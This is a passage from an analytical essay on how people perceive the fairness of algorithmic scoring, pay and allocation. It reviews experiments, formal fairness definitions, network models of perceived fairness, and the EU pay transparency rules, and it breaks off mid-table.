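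This objection works better against some pay gaps than others, because it ignores the reason for them. If Ruth gets more because she drives an electric car and the company announced a bonus for that, Daniel has little to complain about, whether or not he knows what she earns. If the company is testing prices at random, he has had bad luck, which should even out over many trips. If he gets less because his record shows that he is desperate enough to accept it, his complaint is much stronger, and it is more about the company using his need against him than about Ruth having too much. Neither cutting her pay nor keeping it secret would resolve that complaint.

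Secrecy also weakens the landowner's reply. Daniel agreed to $9, but he might have held out for $12 if he had known that Ruth was getting it. People who bargain usually keep something back, and Daniel doesn't tell Uber the lowest price he would accept. But Uber has a record of every offer that he and every other driver have taken or refused, while Daniel has only his own record.

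## Do people judge an algorithm's score by their own result, by others' results, or by its source?

Like Uber drivers, many people scored by an algorithm know little about what others get. If Ruth calls the warehouse's bonus program unfair, she may be reacting to losing her own bonus, to the bonuses other packers got, or to having a program decide instead of a manager. Only her reaction to the other packers' bonuses would be a comparison in Adams's sense. These three factors usually change together at work, so researchers have varied them separately in experiments.

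### Passing, failing and bias

Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, compared how people react to their own result from an algorithm with how they react to its treatment of different groups. In early 2019, 579 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay, read that the site was trying out a new algorithm to decide who gets a "Masters" qualification. This qualification gives workers access to exclusive and often better-paid tasks.

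Each worker saw a table of the algorithm's error rates. In the biased version, it made errors for 2.6% of men and 10.7% of women, with large gaps by age and race too. In the even-handed version, the rate for every group was between 6.2% and 6.5%. The workers then entered their ID, supposedly so that the algorithm could check their record, and were told whether they had passed, but the researchers had assigned passes and fails at random. The workers then answered six questions about the process, which together gave a fairness rating from 1 to 7.

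Failing lowered this rating by 1.03 points on average, and bias lowered it by 0.40. For someone who had expected to pass, the estimates imply these ratings:

| | Even-handed algorithm | Biased algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 4.93 | 4.54 |
| Failed | 3.90 | 3.50 |

The biased algorithm would therefore seem fairer to a worker who passed than the even-handed one would to a worker who failed.

Workers who failed may have given lower ratings out of self-interest or because they thought the algorithm was inaccurate. A worker who believes her work is good has reason to think that an algorithm that fails her has made a mistake, and two of the six questions were about mistakes and the quality of the decisions. However, workers who had expected to fail also gave lower ratings when they did, and for them the result was no evidence of a mistake. Whether the result was favourable therefore seems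 to have mattered in its own right.

It is less clear whether people's own results matter two and a half times as much as bias, the ratio the two figures suggest. Wang and colleagues tested only one set of biased error rates, and larger gaps might have bothered people more. The table also didn't show whether the errors helped or harmed anyone, and wrongly passing many women would favour them. That may be why bias did not clearly lower women's ratings more than men's. Nobody saw the result of another worker with a similar record, so the experiment lacked the kind of referent Adams had in mind.

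Workers without a bachelor's degree reacted much more strongly to failing than those with more than a bachelor's degree. Wang and colleagues suggest that education helps people think beyond their own interests. They may be right, but the most educated group had only 70 people, who may have depended less on the site for their income. The description of how the algorithm was developed made no overall difference, although bias lowered the ratings more if an outside company had built it. The workers had good reason to believe their result was real until the researchers explained the deception at the end, but none of them gained or lost the qualification.

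### A score people had earned

Loefflad and Grossklags (2024), in *How the Types of Consequences in Social Scoring Systems Shape People’s Perceptions*, studied a score that depended on people's own behaviour, unlike the fail in Wang and colleagues' experiment, which nobody had done anything to deserve. In June 2023, they had 375 people at two German universities play 18 rounds of a game for money. In each round, two players started with 10 units each. The first could send some to the second, who received double that amount and decided how much to return. If the first player sent 6 units, he would have 4 left and the second would have 22. Returning 9 would then leave both with 13.

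Everyone began with a score of 1,000 and lost points for returning less than the amount that would make the two players equal. A score of 985 or below counted as bad, and nobody could win points back. After the game, the players imagined that their city had introduced a similar scoring system. For some, a good score would bring cultural perks, and for others it would improve their chance of getting into university.

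The 283 people with good scores found the system more just and more legitimate than the 92 with bad scores did, by about half a standard deviation on each measure. Whether the score affected cultural perks or university admission made no clear difference to either judgement. The gap between passing and failing in Wang and colleagues' experiment was somewhat larger, at about two thirds of a standard deviation.

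The players used real money, but their scores had only imaginary consequences. The scores also weren't assigned at random. Someone who kept most of the money may have thought this was fair, and so rejected the idea of trustworthiness behind the score. She might then have found the system unjust even with a good score. Among players with good scores, those who felt more uneasy about the collection of their data found the system less just.

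People with bad scores also said they would return a larger share of the money if they played again, but this willingness was unrelated to how legitimate they thought the system was. So if workers adjust their behavior in response to a score, their employer can't conclude that they accept it.

### A team-mate with more turns

Claure, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *The social consequences of Machine Allocation Behavior*, paired 232 Mechanical Turk workers to play Tetris, so each had a particular person to compare themselves with. Only one player could place each block, and an allocator decided which. Some pairs read that the allocator was another worker, and others that it was an algorithm. In fact, it was always an algorithm, which either divided the turns equally or gave one player 90% of them.

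| Share of turns | Fairness of the division (1–5) | Fairness of the procedure (1–5) | Closeness to team-mate (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.81 | 2.80 | 2.73 |
| 50% | 3.66 | 3.41 | 3.57 |
| 90% | 3.84 | 3.47 | 3.47 |

Players who got few turns thought the division much less fair than players who got half did. Players who got nearly all the turns thought it at least as fair as an equal split. Like the University of California's better-paid staff, they showed no sign of the discomfort Adams would have expected. They may not have realised how uneven the division was. On average, players with 90% of the turns thought they had about 70%, and those with 10% thought they had about 24%.

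Players who got few turns also felt less close to their team-mate, even though the team-mate had not decided anything. An algorithm that divides up shifts or jobs could similarly damage relationships between colleagues, even when they know that none of them is responsible.

Whether the allocator seemed to be a person or an algorithm made no difference to how fair people thought it was. It did affect how dominant the players with the most turns thought their team-mate was. According to the paper's abstract, the team-mate seemed less dominant under an algorithm, but according to its introduction, more dominant. Claure and colleagues suggest that people may take a machine's division as an objective verdict on who is more capable, which is plausible but not established by their experiment. Players really lost turns, but everyone earned the same $4, so a division of wages might provoke stronger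 reactions.

### The same decision from a person or a machine

Other experiments have found that the source of a decision does matter. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, showed 179 people ten loan applicants and a prediction of whether each would repay. Some participants read that a credit analyst had made the predictions, and others that a statistical model had. The predictions were the same for both sources, and four reliable borrowers were wrongly predicted to default. All four were women in the biased version, while the even-handed version had two women and two men.

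Overall, people rated the model's predictions as less fair than the analyst's by about a third of a standard deviation. There was no clear difference until they saw the first error. After that, biased errors lowered the model's ratings significantly more than the analyst's, while even-handed errors did not. Mok and colleagues conclude that people judge a biased model more harshly than a biased person. The evidence for this is weaker than for the overall gap, because even-handed errors also produced a small difference in the same direction. Still, a biased analyst got about the same ratings as an even-handed model, and two people who had seen the biased analyst described the analyst as fair.

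The participants in Toronto's experiment were onlookers judging fictional loans. They could earn a bonus for guessing which predictions were right, but they were not refused credit themselves.

Earlier research had suggested that the task matters. In 2018 Min Kyung Lee found that people considered human and algorithmic decisions equally fair for mechanical tasks, but human decisions fairer for tasks that seemed to need human judgement, such as hiring. Newman, Fast and Harmon studied hiring in 2020. According to the summary of their work in Johnson and Zhang's *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness* (2025), people often think automated hiring is unfair because it ignores qualitative information about applicants and their circumstances. For example, an applicant might worry that a program will mark her down for two years out of work even if she was caring for a sick parent.

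These early findings came overwhelmingly from Western countries. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies, only one of which collected all its data in China. However, the most important evidence that people can prefer an algorithm comes from a Chinese warehouse.

### Fifty warehouse workers

*The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes a 15-day experiment run with the online retailer Alibaba. Workers called pickers collected goods from the shelves, using lists of about 20 items. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap*, 50 pickers took part, all on an hourly wage. Half received their lists from a person, and the other half scanned a barcode to get theirs from a machine that supposedly used an algorithm. The same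 rule assigned the lists in both groups.

Pickers who got their lists from the machine rated the assignment process about one standard deviation fairer than those who got them from a human distributor, which is a very large difference. They also worked 15.6 to 17.9% more efficiently. They earned nothing for the extra items, so money is unlikely to explain the gain. Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms* reports that Bai attributes it to the workers' belief that the procedure was fair. This resembles Adams's account, in which people adjust their effort to how fair they think the exchange is.

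It is less clear which group changed its behaviour. Before the experiment, pickers took printed lists from a pile on a table, so nobody assigned them. Putting a person in charge may have created a suspicion of favouritism. If so, the difference between the groups may have arisen mainly because the human distributor discouraged pickers, with the machine doing little to motivate them.

Fifty people is also a small sample. The researchers had data on nearly 4,500 lists, but a few unusually fast pickers could still affect the average of a group of 25. The finding is more credible because a second experiment with different warehouse workers gave similar results. The effect also lasted beyond the first day, and UCLA Anderson Review reports that productivity rose most among pickers who were more sensitive to fairness. Americans who imagined working in such a warehouse agreed that the algorithm was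 fairer, so Chinese attitudes to technology are probably not the main reason for the effect.

### Favouritism or neglected inputs?

One explanation could cover both the pickers and the job applicants. A person who hands out lists can save the easy ones for friends, and a machine wouldn't do this. But a machine may miss things about people that somebody who knows them would consider. In terms of Leventhal's rules for fair procedures, people would expect a machine to be more consistent and less influenced by self-interest, but to use less accurate information.

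If this is right, people should prefer a machine when favouritism is easy and individual circumstances matter little, and a person when the reverse is true. The results fit both predictions. Pickers might well suspect a human distributor of favouritism, and assigning a list of 20 items requires little knowledge of the picker. An applicant's two years out of work need more explanation. In the Tetris game, the source made no difference. Neither concern was strong there, since the allocator was a stranger with no friends to favour and one turn is much like another.

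The loan experiment fits this explanation less well. If people worried that a model would miss something about an applicant, they should have rated it lower from the start, but the gap appeared only after the first error. Perhaps people think about missing information only when a decision looks wrong, and then assume that an analyst had noticed something about the applicant that a model could not. Or they may expect fewer errors from a machine and feel let down when it makes them.

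Johnson and Zhang provide newer and more direct evidence from a nationally representative survey of American parents. The parents imagined a school without enough tutoring for everyone and judged several ways of deciding who should get it: an algorithm that predicted which students were at risk, a school counsellor's judgement, parents' requests, fixed rules and a lottery.

Parents on the whole thought an algorithm was a fairer way to decide which children get tutoring than the alternatives, especially a lottery, even though a counsellor or parent might seem better able to understand a child's needs. A lottery is also impartial, so parents seem to have wanted more than impartiality. In their comments, they emphasized whether the help would reach the children who needed it.

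Some parents liked the algorithm because it used impersonal information, which they thought could reduce inequalities between children. Others objected that it ignored what parents know. Liberals and parents with more education or income tended to prefer the algorithm's impersonal approach, while conservatives and poorer or less educated parents put more trust in personal knowledge. Suspicion of favouritism and worry about neglected inputs both seem to be real, but their strength varies between people as well as between tasks. A company cannot assume that an algorithm will seem fairer to all its staff just because the task is mechanical.

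Johnson and Zhang then told the parents that the algorithm was biased against disadvantaged students. Most of those who had rated algorithms as fairer now opposed using them, and opposition was strongest among parents with low incomes or little education, whose children the bias would harm most. This reaction was much stronger than the 0.40 points in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The two studies asked different questions, but the parents also had no result of their own to react to. People may pay more attention to how a system treats groups before they learn how it has treated them personally.

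### When the bias is against one's own group

Sarial-Abi and Giannetti (2026), in *Like Human, Like Algorithm*, ask how people respond when an algorithm discriminates against a group they belong to. Their real-world evidence comes from complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator. Of 2,244 complaints in which older customers mentioned algorithms or software, 264 also used words such as "bias" or "unfair". Those 264 were more negative in tone, which isn't very surprising because software measured the tone from the wording, and words like "unfair" are themselves negative.

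The other evidence comes from four experiments in which people read about imaginary organisations. In one, 191 women read about a firm whose hiring algorithm was biased either against or in favour of female applicants. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the firm 2.53 on average when the bias was against women and 3.55 when it favoured them. Even the higher rating was below the midpoint of 4, although reading that the firm was in a crisis may also have lowered the ratings.

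The remaining experiments varied why the algorithm discriminated. The table shows people's average ratings of the organisation when it had discriminated against their group:

| Participants and scenario | Cause of the discrimination | Rating when they knew the cause | Rating when they didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Americans, a hospital's face recognition | Unrepresentative training data | 3.24 | 4.04 |
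| Black Americans, car insurance prices | A stand-in for race, such as a postcode | 1.81 | 2.34 |
| Women, a university's online courses | Statistics about women | 4.66 | 4.11 |

The hospital ratings measure whether people would recommend the hospital, and the others measure their general attitude. They show how discrimination affects an organisation's reputation, which is related to fairness, but none measures fairness directly.

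Sarial-Abi and Giannetti argue that people object most when an algorithm seems to sort people into social groups as a person would. This fits the idea that an algorithm's main advantage is that it seems impartial. For example, once people learn that an insurer's algorithm uses postcodes as a proxy for race, they see it as no more impartial than a prejudiced clerk.

The milder reaction to statistics about women is harder to explain. A rule that decides what to offer a woman based on what other women have done clearly neglects inputs such as her own interests and abilities. People who worry about neglected inputs should object to it more, yet the women in this experiment objected less. They may have thought that historical facts were objective, or that the university's choice of courses to offer mattered less than a job or an insurance premium. But a woman who never hears about an engineering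 course misses the same opportunity whatever the reason. Sarial-Abi and Giannetti find the result worrying because it could help make discrimination look legitimate.

### What applicants ask for

How people perceive an algorithm can also affect pay before anyone has received a score. On some online job platforms, applicants must state the lowest wage they will accept. In an online experiment, Lakhiwal, Siamionava and Liu (*Devalued by Design?*, 2026) randomly assigned applicants to be evaluated by a person or an algorithm. Women asked for less than men overall, and the gap was significantly wider when the evaluator was an algorithm.

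The researchers link this to whether people believed that the other kind of evaluator would have treated them more fairly, which is the sort of imagined alternative that Folger's theory describes. With an algorithm, men were more likely to believe this and asked for as much as before or more, while women were less likely to believe it and asked for less. So people who could imagine better treatment seem to have held out for better pay. The women do not seem to have lowered their demands because they felt cheated by the algorithm.

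That interpretation is tentative because the researchers randomly assigned the evaluator but not people's beliefs, and people may bid differently when their rent depends on the job. If the effect is real, a platform could pay women less even if its algorithm gave men and women the same scores. Asking women whether a human would have been fairer might not reveal the problem.

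## Can a system satisfy a formal fairness test and still look unfair to the people it scores?

A job platform that recommends men and women at the same rate passes a common test of fairness, even if the applicants think it is unfair. Computer scientists have proposed many such tests, and most involve a comparison, as Adams's theory does. But in his theory Ruth compares herself with somebody she has picked, while in a formal test an auditor makes the comparison, usually from records Ruth will never see.

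### Three formal tests

A system satisfies demographic parity when two groups receive the favourable decision at the same rate:

share of group A approved = share of group B approved

Under statistical parity, a bank that approves 40 of 100 men must also approve 20 of 50 women. The test checks only each applicant's group and result, so the bank passes whichever 20 women it picks. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) point out that parity can hold while the result is "blatantly unfair" to individuals. For example, the bank could lend to creditworthy men but deliberately choose women who are likely to default, then cite those defaults as a reason to stop lending to women.

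Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness instead, which requires that people who are similar for the task receive similar decisions:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here M(x) stands for person x's chances of each possible decision, and D for the difference between two people's chances. The distance d measures how different the two people are in ways relevant to the decision, from 0 (alike) to 1. If Ruth and Daniel are 0.1 apart as borrowers and Daniel has a 70% chance of a loan, Ruth's chance must be between 60% and 80%. A strict cut-off score would fail this test, because someone just above it is certain to get the loan and someone almost identical just below it is certain not to.

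Somebody has to decide how far apart Ruth and Daniel are. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator might set these distances or a civil rights organisation might propose them, and that they should be public and open to revision. They admit that justifying the distances is one of the hardest parts of the approach. In Adams's terms, whoever sets the distances decides which inputs count, and Ruth may disagree. The test also limits how differently a bank may treat similar people without requiring it to treat different people differently, so a bank that gave every applicant the same 50% chance of approval would pass.

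A division is envy-free when nobody would rather have what someone else got. Economists have used this idea since the 1960s, and Balcan and Noothigattu (2018), in *Envy-Free Classification*, applied it to automated decisions:

u(x, h(x)) ≥ u(x, h(x′))

The left side is how much person x values her own result, and the right side is how much she would value the result of another person, x′. Bob doesn't envy Alice if he prefers his credit card for its rewards scheme, even though its annual fee is higher than hers. This test is closer to Adams's theory because it relies on each person's own preferences, though an auditor would normally have to estimate them, for instance from the adverts people click on. However, it leaves out inputs. If Ruth would prefer Daniel's cheaper loan, the bank fails the test even if Daniel has always repaid his debts and Ruth hasn't. When everybody wants the same thing,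 such as a low interest rate, the bank can pass only by giving everybody the same rate.

### When the tests disagree

A system can also pass one formal test while failing another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes the best-known case, a program called COMPAS that many American states and localities use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that COMPAS was unfair to black defendants. The program passed one test because black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. It failed another because, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were much more likely than white defendants to have had a high-risk score.

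Invented figures show how both can be true. Out of 100 people in each group, let 70% of those with a high-risk label reoffend, and 20% of those with a low-risk label:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk label | 60 people, of whom 18 don't reoffend | 20 people, of whom 6 don't reoffend |
| Low-risk label | 40 people, of whom 32 don't reoffend | 80 people, of whom 64 don't reoffend |
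| High-risk labels among those who don't reoffend | 18 of 50 (36%) | 6 of 70 (9%) |

The high-risk label means the same thing in both groups, yet people who would not reoffend are four times as likely to receive it if they belong to group A. Computer scientists have proved that when groups reoffend at different rates, no score can have both the same meaning and the same error rates in each group unless it is perfectly accurate. A person wrongly labelled high-risk therefore has an understandable complaint, even though the system has passed a reasonable test. Some scholars conclude that no statistical measure of this kind settles what is fair.

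Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026) give an example with less at stake, in which an imaginary employment agency uses predictions to hand out places on a job-coaching programme. The same decisions look nearly even or very uneven depending on the measure:

| Measure | White job seekers | Black job seekers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 77% | 72% | 5 points |
| Places, among those whom coaching would get a job | 78% | 69% | 9 points |
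| Places, among everyone (demographic parity) | 88% | 67% | 21 points |
| Places that would lead to a job, among everyone | 69% | 46% | 23 points |

Kandul and colleagues then asked participants which measure suited the situation. Participants who had first worked through ethical guidance about who benefits from coaching and who deserves it chose different measures from those who had not. The earlier studies they review also have conflicting results. In one, people's choices mostly matched demographic parity, while in another, people thought demographic parity less fair than measures that consider who is qualified.

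### What onlookers call fair

Most people never see a formal definition of fairness, so some researchers ask them to judge decisions instead. In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2019) asked Americans to imagine a loan officer with $50,000 and two applicants who each wanted all of it. Participants saw each applicant's loan repayment rate, then rated the fairness of three decisions from 1 to 9: giving all the money to the applicant with the higher rate, splitting it equally, and splitting it in proportion to the rates.

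| Repayment rates | Proportional split |
|---|---|
| 55% and 50% | $26,190 and $23,810 |
| 70% and 40% | $31,818 and $18,182 |
| 90% and 10% | $45,000 and $5,000 |
| 100% and 20% | $41,667 and $8,333 |

In the first experiment, with 200 participants, people rated the proportional split fairer than the equal one for every pair of applicants. They also preferred it to giving everything to one person for the first two pairs, but the preference wasn't clear for the last two. The proportional split follows Adams's equation, with the repayment rate as the only input. In the second pair, for example, both applicants get about $455 per percentage point. The equal split always satisfies individual fairness, because two people who get the same amount can't have been treated too differently. So participants rated a decision that passes a formal test as less fair because it ignored a difference they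 thought mattered.

Saxena and colleagues stress that people judged particular results rather than the definitions behind them. The proportional split always fell between the other two, so some participants may have preferred it only as a compromise. A loan is also an odd reward, because someone who is unlikely to repay $5,000 may be better off without it.

A second experiment, with 1,800 people, added the applicants' race. Participants still preferred the proportional split in nearly every case. But for the two pairs with the widest gaps in repayment rate, they rated giving everything to the better applicant above an equal split only when that applicant was black. None of the fairness definitions that Saxena and colleagues considered allows for this difference, because under all of them race is irrelevant once the repayment rates are known. Participants may have thought that a black applicant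 had overcome more to get a good record, and so counted the record as a larger input.

Grades mattered even more in an experiment on scholarships. In *Balancing Act*, Alkhathlan, Cachel and colleagues (2024) showed 480 Americans how a committee had ranked eight students, with $8,000 for first place, $7,000 for second and so on down to $1,000. The students belonged to two groups, black and white or, in some conditions, "purple" and "yellow". The researchers built the rankings to do well or badly on two measures of group fairness, ARP and NDKL. ARP compares every pair of students from different groups and counts how often each group ranks higher. NDKL checks whether each group has its share of the places at every point down the list, and gives more weight to the top.

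In one case, all four students in one group had better grades than all four in the other. Ranking them by grade gives the first group the top four places, so its students rank higher in all 16 pairs and receive $26,000 of the $36,000. By both measures, this ranking was as unfair as possible, but participants strongly favoured it. They also liked grade-order rankings that happened to satisfy both measures. They seem to have cared much more about the order of the grades than about the balance between groups.

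Participants generally preferred rankings that did well on NDKL to those that did well on ARP. With two groups of four, the rankings that favoured NDKL also stayed closer to the grade order, reversing three or six pairs of students, while those that favoured ARP reversed seven or eight. Alkhathlan and colleagues attribute the preference mainly to this closeness, so it isn't good evidence that NDKL captures what people mean by fairness. People also judged the rankings more favourably when all the grades were between 90 and 100, as Adams would expect, because moving a student with 94 above one with 95 overrides only a small difference in inputs.

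Race made some difference too. When six students with higher grades ranked above two with lower ones, 92% of participants approved if the six were black, compared with 70% if they were white. The scenario involved merit scholarships, which probably encouraged people to think about grades, and no participant stood to win or lose one. Even so, both experiments suggest that a system designed only to equalise groups will look unfair to many onlookers if they can see an input it has overridden.

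People's judgments of their own share can depend on the question they are asked. *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 150 people played pirates dividing ten pieces of treasure among a crew of four. Some were asked whether their share was acceptable, and others whether they wanted to swap with another pirate. When the question was about swapping, envy-free divisions did better than "proportional" ones, in which each pirate gets at least a quarter of the treasure by his own valuation. That is nearly true by definition, because nobody gains from a swap in an envy-free division. When the question was whether the share was acceptable, there was no clear difference between the two.

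### Judging by one's friends

A borrower rarely knows her group's approval rate, but she may know how her friends got on. Charpentier (2025), in *Perceived Fairness in Networks*, models what she would conclude. A network connects each person to some neighbours, meaning the people whose results she can see. She perceives the system as fair if

own outcome ≥ average outcome of her neighbours

where approval counts as 1 and rejection as 0. Take two groups of four people, in which everyone has exactly one friend, and let a bank approve two people in each group:

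| | Results of the two pairs of friends | Who perceives fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | Both approved; both rejected | All four |
| Group B | One approved, one rejected; one approved, one rejected | The two who were approved |

The bank satisfies demographic parity because it approves half of each group. In group A, the rejected people are friends only with each other, so none of them sees a friend do better. In group B, each rejected person has a friend who was approved. Everyone in group A therefore perceives the decisions as fair, but only half of group B does.

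The bank could bring group B up to 100% by giving both of the group's approvals to one pair of friends. That wouldn't help any more people, and choosing borrowers by friendship would be unfair. Masrour, Tan and Esfahanian, who developed an earlier version of the model from Adams's theory, warn in *Fairness Perception from a Network-Centric Perspective* (2020) that someone could exploit the measure this way to mislead people.

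*Fair Division via Social Comparison* (Abebe, Kleinberg and Parkes, 2016) proves that friendships can change whether a division is judged fair. It considers a cake divided among people who like different parts of it and see only their friends' pieces. A division passes the test if everyone values their own piece at least as much as the average of their friends' pieces. Suppose Ruth is one of four people and values her piece at a quarter of the cake, which is a fair share of the whole. She values her two friends' pieces at a quarter and a half, an average of three eighths, so the division fails the test. The fourth person, whom she doesn't know, has a piece she considers worthless. Abebe and colleagues proved that for any two different connected networks of the same people, some division will pass this test in one network and fail it in the other.

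Charpentier also considers people who can see further, to friends of friends and eventually to everybody. Once they see everybody, each person compares her own outcome with the overall approval rate. As long as the bank approves some people and rejects others, everyone it approves perceives fairness and everyone it rejects doesn't. The share of a group that perceives fairness therefore equals its approval rate, so under demographic parity that share is the same in both groups. Charpentier describes this as perceived fairness converging to objective fairness. But these people judge fairness only by whether they got the loan, which is outcome favourability. If the bank rejected everybody, everybody in the model would perceive fairness.

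### Does homophily make a fair system look unfair?

Charpentier's main claim concerns homophily, the tendency of people to have ties to others like themselves. It holds that homophily widens the gap between the shares of two groups that perceive fairness, even under demographic parity. For low levels of homophily, the formula is roughly

gap in perceived fairness ≈ c × ρ × Γ

where c is a positive constant and ρ measures homophily. Γ is the difference between the two groups' average outcomes, minus the difference between the average outcomes their members see among their neighbours.

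Under demographic parity, however, Γ is zero. If the bank approves 50% of each group, someone with 90% of her friends in her own group will on average see

(0.9 × 50%) + (0.1 × 50%) = 50%

of them approved, and so will someone whose friends are evenly mixed. Charpentier acknowledges in a remark that this term vanishes under parity, and that any gap must then come from something else. The example with pairs of friends shows the same thing. Both groups were completely segregated, so a difference in homophily cannot explain why one perceived more fairness than the other. What mattered was whether friends got the same result.

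Homophily can still affect perceived fairness indirectly, through the number of friends people have. A rejected person perceives fairness only if the bank has rejected all of her friends too. With a 50% approval rate and independent decisions, that happens 25% of the time if she has two friends, but only about 6% of the time if she has four. When people mostly make friends within their own group, members of the larger group tend to have more friends, so a smaller share of those rejected will perceive fairness. A system can therefore satisfy parity and still look less fair to the larger group, because its members know more people rather than because their friends are similar to them.

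Charpentier also reports a simulation of 400 people in which the perceived gap rose almost in a straight line with homophily while the actual gap between the groups stayed close to zero. But the description of the simulation doesn't fit this. It draws one group's outcomes from a distribution with an average of 2/3 and the other's from one with an average of 1/3. This part makes up 70% of each person's outcome, and most of the rest depends on how many ties they have. The group part alone should produce an actual gap of about

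0.7 × (2/3 − 1/3) ≈ 0.23

on a scale from 0 to 1, so the simulated system is far from parity.

When groups really are unequal, homophily should make the perceived gap smaller, because better-off people compare themselves with others who are better off, and worse-off people with others who are worse off. With groups of equal size, the two distributions alone imply that about 81% of the better-off group and 19% of the other would perceive fairness if friendships ignored groups, compared with about 54% and 46% under complete segregation. Charpentier's own algebra also implies a smaller gap, so the reported rise needs another explanation. A shrinking gap, with segregation hiding a real injustice, would also fit Stouffer's account of black soldiers in the segregated South, who he thought compared themselves with black civilians nearby.

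### Do people see too much of the popular?

A second claim is that good results look more common than they are when they go to people with many friends. Someone with 50 friends appears in 50 other people's comparisons, and someone with one friend appears in only one. If the people with many friends also get the best loans, everyone else may conclude that good loans are more common than they are. Charpentier states this as an equation, in which the average of what people see among their friends equals the average outcome weighted by each person's number of friends.

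The equation is wrong as it stands. Imagine one approved person with four rejected friends who don't know one another. The approved person sees an average of 0, and each of the others sees an average of 1:

Average of what people see: (0 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.8

Average outcome weighted by ties: (4 × 1 + 4 × 0) / 8 = 0.5

Actual approval rate: 1 / 5 = 0.2

The two averages match only if the first also gives more weight to people with more ties. The proof includes those weights at the start but later omits them.

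In this example the mistake understates how distorted people's view is, but in other networks there may be no distortion at all. Suppose four approved people are all friends with one another, and four rejected people form two separate pairs. Each approved person has three ties and each rejected person has one, so popularity and success are correlated. The approval rate weighted by ties is 0.75. But the approved people see only approvals and the rejected people see only rejections, so the average of what people see is 0.5, which is the true approval rate, and everyone perceives fairness. Popular people's success distorts what others see only if those popular people have enough ties to people who did worse.

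Data from a real network show how much the number of ties can matter. Masrour and colleagues applied their model to 2,212 papers submitted to a machine learning conference in 2020, linking papers if they shared an author or their authors had worked together. The conference accepted 39% of papers with a famous author and 30% of the others. Yet according to the model, there was cause to perceive unfairness for most papers with famous authors but not for most of the others.

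The likely reason is that famous authors have more connections. In this version of the model, people compare a rejected paper only with neighbours that reviewers rated similarly. Of the papers with poor ratings, 6.5% were accepted. If decisions on different papers are independent, a rejected paper with five poorly rated neighbours has about a 71% chance that none of them were accepted, while one with 30 has about a 13% chance. Nobody asked the authors what they thought, so the model predicts grievances among famous researchers but doesn't show that they have any.

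### What the network model leaves out

Masrour and colleagues compare each person only with similar neighbours. Charpentier's version compares each person with all of her neighbours, which removes inputs from the model. If Ruth has missed several payments and her friend Daniel has never missed one, she still perceives unfairness in the model when he gets a loan and she doesn't. If she gets one too, she perceives fairness, however much better her friends' records are. The model therefore measures whether people are ahead of or behind their friends, which is relative advantage rather than equity in Adams's sense.

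Leaving out inputs matters, because the Indian factory workers minded unequal pay much less when they could see a reason for it. Even the earlier version of the model relies on reviewers' ratings of a paper, and a rejected author may well rate her paper higher than the reviewers did.

### Should a fair system also have to seem fair?

Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, propose that a system is fair only if an auditor can formally verify its fairness and the people subject to its decisions judge it fair. They argue that people won't trust or accept a system that seems unjust, and that formal tests miss things people reasonably care about, such as a proper explanation, respectful treatment and a chance to contest the result. Their project is still at an early theoretical stage. They plan workshops and interviews but have not yet assessed an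 actual system.

One objection to testing whether a system seems fair is that people can be wrong. In *Hide, Not Seek*, Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues (2022) gave 360 people another pirate game, in which each could keep a share of treasure or swap it for somebody else's. Some saw everything the other pirates had, while others knew that a few items might be hidden. People were less likely to want a swap when items were hidden, even when swapping would have left them better off. If a system had to seem fair to pass, its owner could improve its chances by hiding the right information. But hiding more doesn't always help. In the 2025 experiment, people accepted their share more often when they could see everyone's treasure than when they could see only their own.

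Charpentier suggests that organisations could reduce perceived discrimination by mixing people's networks or publishing comparative statistics, without changing the outcomes people receive. This corrects a misunderstanding if the system is fair, but if it is unfair, mixing people's networks may only make a justified complaint less likely.

People also disagree about which algorithms are fair. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) asked 1,193 people about algorithms for hiring and bail. Across political and racial groups, people approved of algorithms that ignored group membership and condemned those that favoured historically privileged groups. They split over algorithms that favoured historically marginalised groups. For hiring, liberals rated these as highly as neutral ones, while conservatives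 rated them as badly as discriminatory ones. For bail, the split was between racial minorities and the majority. Telling participants about past discrimination did not change their views of these algorithms, and they disagreed about which groups, if any, were marginalised. A hiring algorithm that had to take a side on which groups are marginalised would therefore seem unfair to some of them.

Lindermayr and colleagues recognise that people may misunderstand how a system works, so they aim for "well-calibrated" judgements, meaning ones that match how fair the system really is. But checking for that match requires already knowing how fair the system is, and the formal tests give conflicting results. It seems more useful to investigate complaints than to count them. If Ruth says that the warehouse's bonus program ignores the hours she spends training new packers, somebody can check whether it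 does and ask whether it should, even if every other packer thinks the program is fair.

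## What can people find out about how others were scored, and does it help?

Checking Ruth's complaint about the bonus program requires knowing how it scored her and the other packers. If the warehouse were in the European Union, she could find out part of this by law. How much she learned would depend on which rule she used, and she couldn't simply get Daniel's score under any of them.

### Averages for employees

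The Pay Transparency Directive of 2023 is meant to end unequal pay between women and men. Under the text adopted by the Council of the EU, employees can ask for their own pay level and the average pay of women and of men who do the same work or work of equal value, and the employer must answer in writing within two months. Pay includes bonuses, so a bonus set by a program counts. Employers must also make their criteria for setting pay easily accessible, and they cannot use contracts to forbid employees from disclosing their pay.

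Suppose eight packers in an Italian warehouse earn these amounts:

| | Weekly pay | Average |
|---|---|---|
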